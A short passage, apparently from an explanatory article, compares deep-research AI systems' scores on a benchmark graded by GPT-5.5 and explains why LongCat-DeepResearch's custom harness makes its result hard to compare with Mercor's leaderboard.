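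Newer systems should therefore be compared with the GPT-5.5 column. In September 2026, LongCat-DeepResearch scored 51.35, which is 8.35 points above o3's new score and 5.95 above o3's original score. In the same comparison, the research products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 48.18, 47.16 and 46.72.

The highest published score is 56.1%, on Mercor's leaderboard in August 2026. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, each model attempts each task once, using the same web research agent with at most 100 steps, and GPT-5.5 grades the reports one criterion at a time. The LongCat developers instead used their own software to plan, research and edit each report. That software alone raised their previous model's score from 33.13 to 48.68, so the gap between LongCat's 51.35 and the leaderboard's 56.1 doesn't show which underlying model is better.
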